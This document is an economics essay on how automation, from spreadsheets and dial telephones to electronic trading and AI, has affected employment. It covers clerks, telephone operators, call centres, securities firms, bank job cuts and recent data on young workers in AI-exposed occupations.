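
Clerks and accountants together numbered about 2.6 million at both the start and the end of the period, while total American employment grew by more than half. If all the clerks' work had moved to accountants and demand for financial information had grown with the economy, the combined number should have grown too. Some of the work must have gone to software, to managers who now do their own calculations, or to occupations outside the count.

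The remaining clerks' pay rose as software took over their simplest tasks, which suggests that the work itself also changed. Clerks now do some of what an accountant might once have done.

Craig describes improved bookkeeping programs in banking that let one person do the work of many. Jobs that required education beyond high school rose from less than a tenth of bank payrolls in 1975 to nearly twice that share by 1995.

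Most bookkeeping clerks did not become accountants. A clerk typically has some college education but no degree, while an accountant usually needs a bachelor's degree and often a licence. A 45-year-old clerk whose employer bought spreadsheet software could not easily become an accountant, so the new accounting jobs probably went mainly to graduates. Demand for accountants also rose for reasons unrelated to spreadsheets, including a larger economy and stricter rules on company reporting.

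Bessen found similar pairs in other offices. Desktop publishing reduced the number of typographers and increased the number of graphic designers, and automatic phone systems replaced company switchboard operators while firms hired more receptionists. He therefore argued that job losses should be measured across broad groups of occupations. In the three groups that used computers most, employment grew faster than the labour force in the three decades after the personal computer arrived. Office work as a whole did not shrink, but the number of typists did, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) projects a further fall from 40,400 jobs to 26,500 by 2035.

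The comparison with AI is limited because spreadsheets did only the arithmetic. People still had to decide what to calculate and what the answer meant, so they could spend more time on that work. AI can also draft the assumptions and the commentary. In the example, that would shorten the analyst's hour of thinking, and the company would need still more versions of its budget to keep the analyst busy.

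### Telephone operators

Telephone operators are the best-documented case of a machine taking over nearly all of a common clerical job. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened between 1920 and 1940 to American operators and to the young women who would have become operators without automation.

Telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. As more people bought telephones, the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of customers, so calls passed through more operators and the cost of the system rose. In 1920 about 2 per cent of working women in the United States were operators, nearly all of them young, white and American-born. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer.

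In the 1890s, inventors built a mechanical switch that let callers with a dial on their telephone connect their own calls. AT&T tried the equipment in 1902 and found that it did not compare well with operators on cost or performance. By 1917 the equipment had improved and operators had become more expensive. AT&T's engineers began recommending it for large cities, where they expected to need up to 80 per cent fewer operators. Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of the company's network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The last exchanges changed to dial in 1978.

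#### How the study worked

Because the rollout was slow, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had changed to dial with similar ones that still had operators. They found the changeover dates in AT&T's archives and in more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers, which announced when residents should start dialling. They concentrated on 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once, within a few minutes. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched.

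To learn what happened to later generations, they compared young women's jobs in each city before and after the change, using the complete census records from 1910 to 1940. To learn what happened to the operators themselves, they had to find the same women ten years later, which is hard because most changed their names when they married. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted on FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators, around a sixth of those they were looking for in 1920 and in 1930, and adjusted the sample to make it more representative. They compared each operator with other working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood.

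| | Women already working as operators | Young women who came later |
|---|---|---|
| Operator jobs | Less likely to be operators ten years later | 50 to 80 per cent fewer worked as operators |
| Chance of having any job | Lower, especially for older women | No lower than in other cities |
| Type of work | More often in lower-paying occupations | Secretarial work at similar pay, or restaurant work at lower pay |

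Operators left at a rate of up to 40 per cent a year, so many women had held the job. Among later entrants, automation may have eliminated a first job for 10 to 15 per cent of women in the most affected age groups. Yet their employment rate did not fall, and the limited wage data show no sign that they had to accept markedly lower pay overall.

High turnover should also have made the change easier for the women already working as operators, because a company could have made almost the whole cut without dismissing anyone. AT&T needed two or three years to prepare an exchange. If 40 per cent of operators leave each year and the company replaces none of them, only 22 in 100 remain after three years, about the number the engineers thought a large city would need. These operators still did worse than similar women, because those who would have stayed and made a career of it lost the chance, and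 women at that time had few other jobs with prospects.

#### Why other jobs appeared

Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers inventing uses for workers who had become easier to hire. They conclude that the productivity gains from dialling were low and that dialling created extra demand for other workers only inside the telephone industry, so cheaper telephone calls do not explain why the later cohorts found work. Jobs recovered less well in cities that depended on manufacturing, or where the Depression had left demand weak.

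That is encouraging evidence for the economy as a whole, but not for people in the occupation. The result also depended on other employers wanting the same workers. In the 1920s and 1930s, offices were expanding and needed people who could write neatly and deal politely with the public. If AI does both customer-service and secretarial work, other employers may not need the customer-service staff it displaces.

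Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that the share of jobs at stake was small compared with the share AI or robots might affect, though they point out that today's technologies rarely eliminate an occupation so abruptly. Although each city switched to dial service overnight, the country had nearly 60 years to adapt, whereas chatbots can reach every call centre in the same year.

### Call centres

Call centres are the modern counterpart of the switchboard, and AI is already doing some of their work. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data company Revelio Labs finds that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline started in rich countries.

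The Philippines is one of the largest suppliers of call-centre services. Its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That was an increase of nearly 4 per cent, to 1.68 million. The figures come from industry associations, which have an interest in reporting growth.

The Philippine and Revelio figures can both be true. The Philippine figure covers 2025 and includes back-office work such as processing claims, while Revelio's runs into 2026 and covers only call centres. Work may also be moving to the Philippines. If a company closes a call centre of 1,000 people in Ohio and opens one of 800 in Manila, world employment falls and Philippine employment rises.

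AI may be encouraging employers to move call-centre work abroad. Fortune (2026) reports research on an earlier AI tool that translated listings on eBay and raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AI may now be having a similar effect on hiring, by making language less of an obstacle to employing people in other countries. In that case AI would add jobs in Manila partly by removing them elsewhere. Others quoted by Fortune think call centres are surviving only because the technology isn't good enough yet, which would make the job growth in Manila temporary.

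#### What AI can account for

A customer-support study published in 2025 found that AI assistance helped staff resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. If every call centre had achieved that gain and the number of calls had stayed the same, employment would have fallen by 13 per cent, but it has fallen by 5.3 per cent. Either many centres have gained less than 15 per cent, or the amount of work has grown, by as much as 9 per cent if every centre achieved the full gain.

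*The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence* cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 20 per cent of customer-service leaders had cut staff because of AI, while 55 per cent said staffing was stable and they were handling more customers. In that second group, demand has kept up with productivity.

Revelio's strongest evidence for an AI effect comes from call centres in middle-income countries. Their employment moved in step with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then stalled or shrank while other office employment kept growing. A general slowdown would have affected both. According to the South Korean news site Newsway (2026), Goldman Sachs also found that job growth has slowed since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI. Call centres were among the clearest cases, and the effect was strongest in rich countries such as Germany, Australia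 and the United States.

This comparison can't rule out causes that affected call centres alone. Customers had been moving to websites and apps for years, and some companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when more people shopped and banked from home. Revelio says only that the decline coincided with the rise of chatbots. AI probably explains some of the fall, but nobody has yet measured how much.

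The Philippine total is inconclusive too. The economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in his Straits Times article that firms can cut some posts while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without automation. The industry has lowered its target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, but the old target would have required growth of about 9.6 per cent a year, which looks unrealistic with or without AI. American politicians are also considering measures to bring call-centre work back to the United States, and clients may delay expansion abroad until they know the outcome.

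Among people in middle-income countries who leave call centres for other jobs, only 10.8 per cent move into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half go to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. This resembles what happened to the telephone operators, except that the office jobs these workers move into are also exposed to AI.

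### How long demand kept up

A rising headcount means that demand outgrew productivity, so the dates below come mostly from employment figures.

| Job | Did demand outgrow productivity? | For how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | Yes overall, though only just while cash machines were spreading | About 40 years, from 1970 to 2010 | Mobile banking and branch closures, after deregulation had helped to fill the country with branches |
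| Accounting clerks | No | Not at any point between 1980 and 2018, taking the period as a whole | Software did the routine work, and some of the rest moved to analysts and managers |
| Accountants | Yes | More than 40 years | It had not ended by 2022, and official projections to 2034 show further growth |
| Telephone operators | Yes, while people connected the calls | About 40 years, from the first exchanges in the late 1870s to around 1920 | The dial, one city at a time |
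| Call-centre staff | Yes worldwide until the end of 2023, and in the Philippines through 2025 | At least 14 years | Still uncertain, with chatbots the likeliest single cause |

Tellers and telephone operators lost their jobs even though people made more calls and moved more money. Customers could dial calls and use banking apps themselves, so additional calls and payments no longer needed a clerk, and even a very high price elasticity of demand would not have saved those jobs. Cotton mills, by contrast, shed workers once customers had nearly all the cloth they wanted.

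## Trading volume and jobs in finance

Trading volume, the number or value of securities traded in a period, is finance's closest equivalent to the yards of cloth that Bessen used to study cotton mills. Stock exchanges have for more than a century counted the shares traded, whereas nobody can count how much advice a bank gives. American investors now trade about seven times as many shares a day as they did in 2000, while New York's securities firms employ almost the same number of people as they did then.

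### What volume measures

For each trade, a broker takes the customer's order, a trader finds someone to take the other side, and settlement clerks make sure that the buyer gets the shares and the seller gets the money. If each clerk can process a fixed number of trades a day, handling twice as many trades takes twice as many clerks.

Published volume figures usually count shares, though, and an order for 100,000 shares takes a clerk no longer than an order for 100. Very cheap shares inflate the count. In April 2025, shares priced below a dollar made up 13 per cent of American volume, according to Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2025). Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, also reduce the work by netting purchases against sales. If a firm's customers buy 1,000,000 shares of a company in a day and sell 990,000, the firm receives a single delivery of 10,000. If both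 figures double, it still receives a single delivery, of 20,000.

Many people in the industry don't process trades. *The Street, the City and the State* (2026), from the industry's trade association, SIFMA, counts 1.16 million American securities jobs in November 2025, and nearly 400,000 financial advisers at brokerage firms. These advisers don't gain clients when hedge funds' computers trade twice as much. Investment bankers depend on companies wanting to raise money. *Wall Street on track for record profits* (Peck, 2026) reports that Wall Street's fees from helping companies sell shares and bonds rose 68 per cent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, while the number of shares traded rose 18 per cent.

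Regulation can add staff even when trading volume is falling. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, told shareholders in 2016 that the bank had 43,000 people working on controls, up from 24,000 in 2011, while American share volume fell by about 12 per cent over the same years. Products have also become more complicated. SIFMA's *Quarterly Report* (2026) gives 60.8 million options contracts traded a day in 2025, against 11.4 million in 2007. An option is a right to buy or sell at a set price until a set date. Firms have to track it until it expires, and share volume doesn't measure that work.

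### Cheap trading, volatility and rising prices

Trading volume can grow for several reasons, but only the growth caused by lower trading costs counts as the demand response in the break-even condition. Researchers have measured this response mostly by studying taxes on trades. In 1997 China raised its stamp duty on share trades from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, which increased the total cost of trading by about a third. Baltagi, Li and Li (2006) found that volume fell by about a third, an elasticity of roughly 1. For London, Jackson and O'Donnell (1985) at the Bank of England estimated an elasticity of about 0.5 in the short run and 1.65 in the long run.

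Those elasticities are too low to protect the jobs of people who process trades. An investor's cost includes taxes, exchange fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the wages of the broker's staff. If wages were a fifth of the total, the break-even elasticity would be 5, even if the broker passed on the whole saving. Volume could still grow fast enough to keep the staff employed, but most of the growth would have to come from something other than cheaper processing.

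Volatility is one such source, because investors rush to buy, sell or protect themselves when prices swing. The usual measure of volatility is the VIX, an index of how much options traders expect American share prices to move over the next month.

| Year | Average VIX | Shares traded a day (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 31.5 | 9.8 |
| 2013 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| 2019 | 15.4 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29.3 | 10.9 |
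| 2024 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| 2025 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| First half of 2026 | 19.4 | 20.1 |

Trading volume fell by more than a third between 2009 and 2013 as markets calmed, although trading had not become more expensive. It rose by more than half in 2020. In April 2025, when President Trump announced new tariffs, the VIX rose 46 per cent in a month and volume rose 21 per cent, by Rosenblatt's figures. A firm that hired permanent staff to handle a month of such high volume would soon have too many.

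Investors traded 74 per cent more shares in 2024 than in 2019, although volatility was almost the same in both years. Large American online brokers stopped charging commissions in October 2019. *Growth of U.S. Equities Volumes and Rise of Retail* (2024), by the exchange company Cboe, attributes part of the growth to individual investors, especially in shares priced below a dollar. At an elasticity of 1, the total cost of trading would have to fall by 43 per cent to produce a 74 per cent rise in volume. Commissions may have made up that much of the cost for some small investors, but big institutions already paid very little, so cheaper trading probably explains only part of the increase.

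Rising share prices increase trading volume in dollars even when the number of shares traded stays the same. BusinessDay reports that American investors traded a record $1.03 trillion of shares a day in January 2026, about 50 per cent more than a year earlier, with volatility low. Share prices rose 15 per cent over the same period. Without that rise, the increase in volume would have been about 30 per cent.

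### The paperwork crisis

In the late 1960s Wall Street did not have enough clerks to process its trades. Average daily volume on the New York Stock Exchange rose from about 6 million shares in 1965 to 13 million in 1968. Shares existed as paper certificates, so after each sale someone had to find the certificate, check it, carry it to the buyer's broker and have the company's agent register the new owner. Most brokers did this by hand or with computers they had just installed.

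Output per clerk could not double in three years, and brokers could not train new clerks fast enough. By December 1968, brokers had failed to deliver more than $4 billion of securities on time. The exchange had been closing on Wednesdays since June so that back offices could catch up. It was limiting trading because firms had too few workers, whereas the usual worry about automation is that there will be too few jobs.

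Trading volume on the exchange then fell, averaging under 12 million shares a day in 1970, and brokers that had hired heavily and bought computers could no longer cover their costs. More than a hundred firms closed or merged. Many clerks lost their jobs because customers were trading less, while the machines meant to replace the clerks were still causing errors.

The lasting remedy was to stop moving paper certificates. The Depository Trust Company, which the industry set up in 1973, kept certificates in a vault and recorded changes of ownership in its books. The National Securities Clearing Corporation, set up in 1976, netted trades between brokers. In 1968 brokers had five business days to deliver shares and often missed the deadline. Since May 2024 American firms have had one business day, and they handle hundreds of times as many shares.

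Settlement clerks lost nearly all of their old work because they no longer had to carry, count and check certificates. If trading volume had stayed at its 1968 level, the depository would have eliminated most of their jobs. But without the depository, the market could not have handled the volumes of the 1980s, and traders, salespeople and programmers would have had much less work.

### After fixed commissions

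Until 1975 the New York Stock Exchange set the commissions that its members charged, so a broker who cut costs could not cut prices to win customers, and pass-through in the break-even formula was close to zero. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the industry's regulator, ended fixed commissions on 1 May 1975. Large institutions soon paid about half as much per share, and discount brokers such as Charles Schwab began to compete for individual investors.

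Average daily volume on the exchange rose from about 19 million shares in 1975 to 45 million in 1980. If the total cost of trading had halved, that would imply an elasticity of about 1.25. This estimate is biased upward because the market was also recovering from the crash of 1973–74, and downward because commissions were only part of the cost.

The next two decades were the best period for jobs. The employment figures below are rounded payroll counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Trading volumes for 1990 and 2000 come from the US Census Bureau's *Transaction Activity in Equities, Options, and Security Futures* (2009).

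| Year | New York Stock Exchange volume (shares a day) | US securities industry jobs | Shares a day per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 45 million | About 230,000 | About 200 |
| 1990 | 157 million | About 420,000 | About 370 |
| 2000 | 1,042 million | About 750,000 | About 1,400 |

Trading volume rose 23-fold while volume per job rose sevenfold, so employment more than tripled. Commissions fell far too little to explain the growth in volume. Americans were moving their pensions and savings into shares, companies were issuing more shares, and financial firms were hiring people to sell mutual funds and arrange mergers. Someone in 1980 who considered only the effect of computers would have forecast a much smaller industry.

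### Floors and trading desks

Electronic trading changed jobs that had been safe from earlier automation. A broker on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange carried a customer's order to a specialist, who ran the market in that share and matched buyers with sellers. Computers could already send small orders to the floor in the 1970s, but people still completed the trades. Software took over the matching as well after American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar in 2001 and new rules in the mid-2000s favoured fast electronic markets.

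More than 5,000 people worked on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange at its peak, and a few hundred do now. Trading volume grew as they left. The exchange handled 1.0 billion shares a day in 2000, and its parent group handled 2.8 billion in 2007. By then, however, the group had also bought Arca, an all-electronic exchange that accounted for about 39 per cent of the value traded on the two markets in 2007, according to the Census Bureau. Much of the additional volume therefore never needed floor workers.

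The best-known example from inside a bank is Goldman Sachs's New York cash equities desk, which buys and sells ordinary shares for large clients. The desk had 600 traders in 2000 and two by 2017, when about 200 computer engineers supported the programs that did the rest of the trading, Nanette Byrnes reported that year in MIT Technology Review. American share volume more than doubled over the same period. If all the engineers worked for that desk, about 200 people were doing the work that 600 had done.

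Goldman's total staff grew from about 22,600 in 2000 to 36,600 in 2017, while the traders' jobs disappeared. Asset management, lending, compliance and technology expanded, and technology employed about a quarter of the staff. Few traders could have moved straight into the engineering jobs.

### Volume per worker since 2000

The 2000 volume figure has to combine the two main markets for comparison with New York's workforce. In 2000, the New York Stock Exchange averaged 1.04 billion shares a day and Nasdaq averaged 1.75 billion, according to Mondo Visione's *Nasdaq Concludes Record Share And Dollar Volume Year Composite Index Finishes Lower* (2001). The employment figures for 2000 and 2024 are the New York State Comptroller's, as reported by eFinancialCareers, and the preliminary 2025 count is from BNN Bloomberg (2026).

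| | 2000 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares traded a day in the US | 2.8 billion | 12.2 billion | 17.6 billion |
| Securities jobs in New York City | 201,100 | 201,500 | 198,200 |
| Shares a day per job | 13,900 | 60,500 | 88,800 |

Trading volume per worker rose 4.4-fold between 2000 and 2024, or about 6 per cent a year. Total volume rose just as fast, so the city ended the period with only 400 more jobs than it started with. Employment had fallen in between, to about 175,700 by May 2021, even though investors traded over 60 per cent more shares that year than in 2019.

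The 2025 count is probably too low. *It's been a good year for finding financial services jobs* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the Comptroller expects firms to add 5,300 jobs in 2026, which would be the fifth year of growth. That implies that the fall of 3,300 jobs in 2025 disappeared when the Comptroller's office revised the data, as similar falls had in earlier years, so there was apparently no loss for AI to have caused. On these figures, the city would have about 207,000 securities jobs by the end of 2026. At the trading volumes of the first half of the year, that would be about 97,000 shares a day per job, seven times the figure for 2000.

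The result depends on how Nasdaq counted its trades. In 2000, many of them went through dealers, so one sale from an investor to another could be counted twice. *Trading Volume NASDAQ and the NYSE* found that the overstatement had grown even after electronic networks took over most Nasdaq trading. If Nasdaq's true volume in 2000 was half the reported figure, volume per New York worker rose more than sixfold by 2024.

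Moving jobs out of the city raises its trading volume per worker without raising output, as when a settlement clerk in Dallas takes over work once done in Manhattan. New York State had 34 per cent of American securities jobs in 1990, 23 per cent in 2010 and just under 19 per cent in 2025, by SIFMA's count. Between 2015 and 2025 Texas added 30,100 of these jobs and New York State 20,800. For the country as a whole, volume per worker roughly tripled between 2000 and 2024, while employment grew by about half.

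The extra demand for trading seems to have come mostly from the rising value of the market. Investors traded $35.6 trillion of American shares in 2000, when listed companies were worth $15.1 trillion, so they turned the whole market over about 2.4 times. Rosenblatt's figures imply trading of about $605 billion a day in 2024, or $153 trillion over the year. Listed companies were then worth $62 trillion, which gives a turnover of about 2.5. Although trading had become far cheaper, investors were hardly trading a given holding more often.

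The comparison starts at the height of the dot-com boom, when trading was unusually heavy, so the later growth looks smaller. Correcting for Nasdaq's double counting would lower the 2000 turnover to about 1.7, which would mean turnover has since risen by nearly half. Even then, most of the increase in dollar volume reflects a more valuable stock market. New York's traders and brokers kept their jobs largely because the market grew, and a long fall in share prices would show whether cheap trading can support as many of them.

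### What customers pay for finance

If computers made financial services cheaper, customers should be paying less for each dollar that the industry manages. Thomas Philippon (2015), an economist at New York University, tested this in *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* He divided the industry's income, meaning its wages and profits, by the value of the loans, shares, deposits and other assets that it created and managed. This ratio stayed between about 1.5 and 2 per cent for some 130 years, so both before and after computers arrived, Americans paid financial firms about $15,000 to $20,000 a year on each $1 million of assets.

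Philippon's result covers all of finance, including mortgages and insurance, so it doesn't contradict the fall in the price of a trade. Financial firms may have kept the savings from cheaper trades as higher pay and profits, or customers may have spent them on more finance, such as more frequent trading or actively managed funds. Either would leave the total cost unchanged, but they would affect jobs differently because only the second creates more work.

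An industry whose income stays at 2 per cent of assets can keep its staff as long as assets grow as fast as pay per worker. That helps explain how finance adopted so much technology without shrinking. The usual Jevons argument, that lower prices raise demand, fits poorly here because customers as a whole saw no price cut. AI could break the pattern if it let cheaper competitors win customers from banks and fund managers, though computers could have done the same for decades and the unit cost barely changed.

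Pay for securities jobs in New York rose. Butcher puts the 2025 average at $562,000, including a $247,000 bonus, although 64 per cent of employees have traditionally earned $250,000 or less.

### Bank staffing in 2025 and 2026

Banks' recent announcements mostly concern people who process accounts, answer calls, write software or check other people's work. In May 2025 Marianne Lake, who runs JPMorgan Chase's consumer bank, told investors that its operations staff would fall by about 10 per cent over five years. That October the finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank had a strong bias against hiring more people to meet new needs. JPMorgan had made a record profit of $58.5 billion in 2024, and it employed about 317,000 people, some 60,000 more than five years earlier.

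A 10 per cent cut in operations staff over five years is about 2 per cent a year, less than the share of staff who leave a bank each year anyway. The productivity gain behind the cut could be much larger. If the consumer bank's accounts grow by 3 per cent a year, 10 per cent fewer operations staff will be handling 16 per cent more accounts after five years, a 29 per cent rise in accounts per worker.

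Bank of America's workforce fell from about 288,000 at the end of 2010 to 213,000 at the end of 2024, while its deposits nearly doubled, from about $1.0 trillion to almost $2.0 trillion. Deposits per employee rose from $3.5 million to $9.2 million, an increase of about 80 per cent after inflation. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has often said that the bank reduced its workforce mainly by not replacing people who left.

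AI did not cause the fall in Bank of America's headcount, which was down to about 204,000 by 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and has grown a little since. Part of the early reduction came from closing a large operation that handled bad mortgages after the financial crisis, so the growth in deposits per employee overstates the gain in productivity. The rest came from branch closures, mobile banking and ordinary software.

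#### Barclays

In October 2026 Barclays said it would cut about 5,000 jobs during the year, roughly 5 per cent of its 93,000 staff. It had already cut 1,000 in the first half. Mawson (2026), in *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*, reports that the restructuring should save more than £1.1 billion in 2027. About 60 per cent of the measures affect support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive", as the finance director, Anna Cross, put it.

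Demand for Barclays' services had not collapsed. The bank's profit for the quarter rose 12 per cent to £2.3 billion, according to Business Standard's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026). The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026) quotes the bank's aim to "structurally reduce the cost base to generate capacity for investment", so some of the savings may pay for other jobs later, at Barclays or its suppliers.

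Mawson also reports that better technology for customers cut calls to Barclays' call centres by 10 per cent in a year, and that the number of employees per branch fell by about 10 per cent. If call-centre staff had also become 5 per cent more productive, Barclays would need 14 per cent fewer of them (0.90 ÷ 1.05 is 0.86). As with bank tellers, most of that reduction would come from customers no longer needing a person, and about a third from faster staff.

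#### Standard Chartered and HSBC

Standard Chartered plans to cut 7,000 roles over four years as it adopts more AI, according to *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026). Its chief executive, Bill Winters, denied that the purpose was simply to cut costs and said the bank was replacing "in some cases, lower-value human capital". He later apologised for upsetting colleagues, according to Norman.

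HSBC plans deeper cuts in a smaller part of the business. Cameron cites a Bloomberg report that the bank will cut about half of the management and specialist positions in its British wealth division and 70 per cent of its financial advisers, partly by using AI to serve affluent clients. If the number of clients stayed the same and all kept an adviser, each remaining adviser would have more than three times as many clients on average. HSBC does not seem to expect enough new clients to keep all its current advisers busy.

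Most bank automation so far has affected clerks rather than specialists. David Parsons, an employment lawyer, told Bloomberg that the middle office is vulnerable in this wave of automation, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Workers Feel Unmoored as CEOs Talk AI-Related Cuts* (2026). The middle office sits between the traders and the settlement staff, checking risks and confirming trades. Parsons also warned that layoffs falling mainly on women in administrative jobs, or on junior staff, could lead to discrimination claims, a cost he thinks banks underestimate.

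### Which cuts are due to AI

Reporters asked C. S. Venkatakrishnan, Barclays's chief executive, how many of the bank's 5,000 job cuts were directly due to AI, and he gave no number. He said that years of investment in technology and simpler processes were behind "the bulk of the efficiency gains", according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026). He called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake", though he expected it to matter more in future.

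Headlines on the day, such as Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026), tended to give AI the larger role. Sharon Graham, leader of the trade union Unite, accused the bank of using AI as an excuse to discard loyal staff. Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, told Cameron that it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, because Barclays was also cutting costs and modernising its systems more generally. But he thought the announcement was a sign that AI investment was starting to affect banks' employment decisions.

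The savings figure supports Maple. Savings of £1.1 billion across 5,000 jobs come to £220,000 per job, far more than a typical call-centre worker or developer costs. If each job cut saved £100,000, the total would be £500 million, and the other £600 million would have to come from elsewhere, such as old computer systems, buildings and suppliers. Job cuts are one part of Barclays' broad cost programme, and AI accounts for some of those cuts.

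Bank executives also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. Investors may respond better to cuts attributed to new technology than to cuts attributed to excessive costs, while staff and politicians may respond worse. An executive's statement that AI did or did not cause the cuts is not good evidence by itself.

Whether the software was AI or a better mobile app matters for forecasts, though it makes little difference to the people losing their jobs or to the headcount identity. If ordinary modernisation explains most of the cuts, they continue a trend seen at Bank of America and elsewhere since 2010, and they can't confirm Morgan Stanley's forecast that AI will remove up to a fifth of European bank jobs. AI's own effect would then be small or still to come.

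Announcements also leave out the jobs that banks never advertise. Crosman (2026) reports in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* that banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they adopt AI.

New York's securities firms are a useful test of whether more business leads to more jobs, because business has been so strong in 2026. Their profits for the first half were $45.9 billion, 51 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Peck. SpaceX made the largest stock-market debut in history, mergers reached a record, and volatile markets raised trading income. Firms spent 19 per cent more on pay in the first half, but the Comptroller expects them to add only 5,300 jobs this year, an increase of about 2.6 per cent. Most of the gains have gone to shareholders and existing employees.

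## What employment data have shown since 2022

Total American employment has kept growing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and so has employment in most of the jobs that AI could affect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to follow a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time staff. It sorts occupations into fifths by the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. By June 2026, employment at these firms had risen about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth.

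Unemployment figures also show little difference between workers more and less exposed to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that the unemployment rate had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed. According to a review published by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, the mix of occupations has changed about as fast since ChatGPT appeared as it did after commercial computers and the commercial internet arrived. But a large change in a small group can have little effect on national totals. Most of the dispute is about workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

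### Young workers in exposed jobs

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The widely quoted figure of 13 per cent comes from the first version of their paper, which used a regression that removed changes affecting a whole firm.

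The 19 per cent gap is larger than the share of jobs lost. Of every 100 workers in this age group in November 2022, 57 had jobs in the two most exposed fifths and 43 had other jobs. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, or 98 in total, so growth in less exposed jobs made up for about two-thirds of the decline. The gap also widens when graduates take less exposed jobs because nobody is hiring in exposed ones, since this lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. If ten people moved from one group of 100 to another, the gap would be 18 per cent (90 ÷ 110 is 0.82), although nobody had lost work.

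The change came through hiring. Young workers left or lost exposed jobs less often than before 2022, and departures fell at least as much as in less exposed jobs, but firms hired fewer replacements. National surveys also show weaker hiring. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that the rates at which people find and switch jobs have fallen more for highly exposed workers than for others since language models appeared.

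The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation increase in that kind of use, and the effect shrinks steadily with age. Employment held steady or grew in occupations where people mostly work with the model. Higher interest rates alone would not obviously produce this pattern. However, the classification is done by an AI model and covers only conversations with one company's model.

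Base pay has hardly diverged between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. This may be because employers are slow to change pay, or because AI is taking over simple tasks, as software did for accounting clerks, whose pay rose. The data leave out bonuses and share awards, which are largest in the exposed jobs.

### Interest rates, education and the choice of data

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet, who both work for Google, which sells AI, argue that hiring fell too early for AI to be the main cause. In 238 million American job postings, they found that postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March. Almost half of the fall in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported among young software engineers and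 customer-service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI began selling a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for companies.

A general hiring freeze would also look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms stop hiring for a year but dismiss nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it.

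This arithmetic weakens one reply to Iscenko and Curto Millet, that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. If firms in the example permanently hired 20 per cent fewer 22-year-olds, the youngest group would be 5 per cent smaller after one year, 10 per cent after two and 20 per cent after four, and would then stop shrinking. A single cut in hiring during 2022 could therefore keep widening the gap until 2026. Real firms also hire 24-year-olds and lose some juniors, which would shorten the process. If the gap continues to widen through 2027, hiring must have fallen further.

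A stronger reply, from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, is that jobs highly exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity changes the estimated fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs, relative to the least exposed fifth, only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The sensitivity estimates predate 2020, though, and may understate how office employers responded to the rate rises of 2022.

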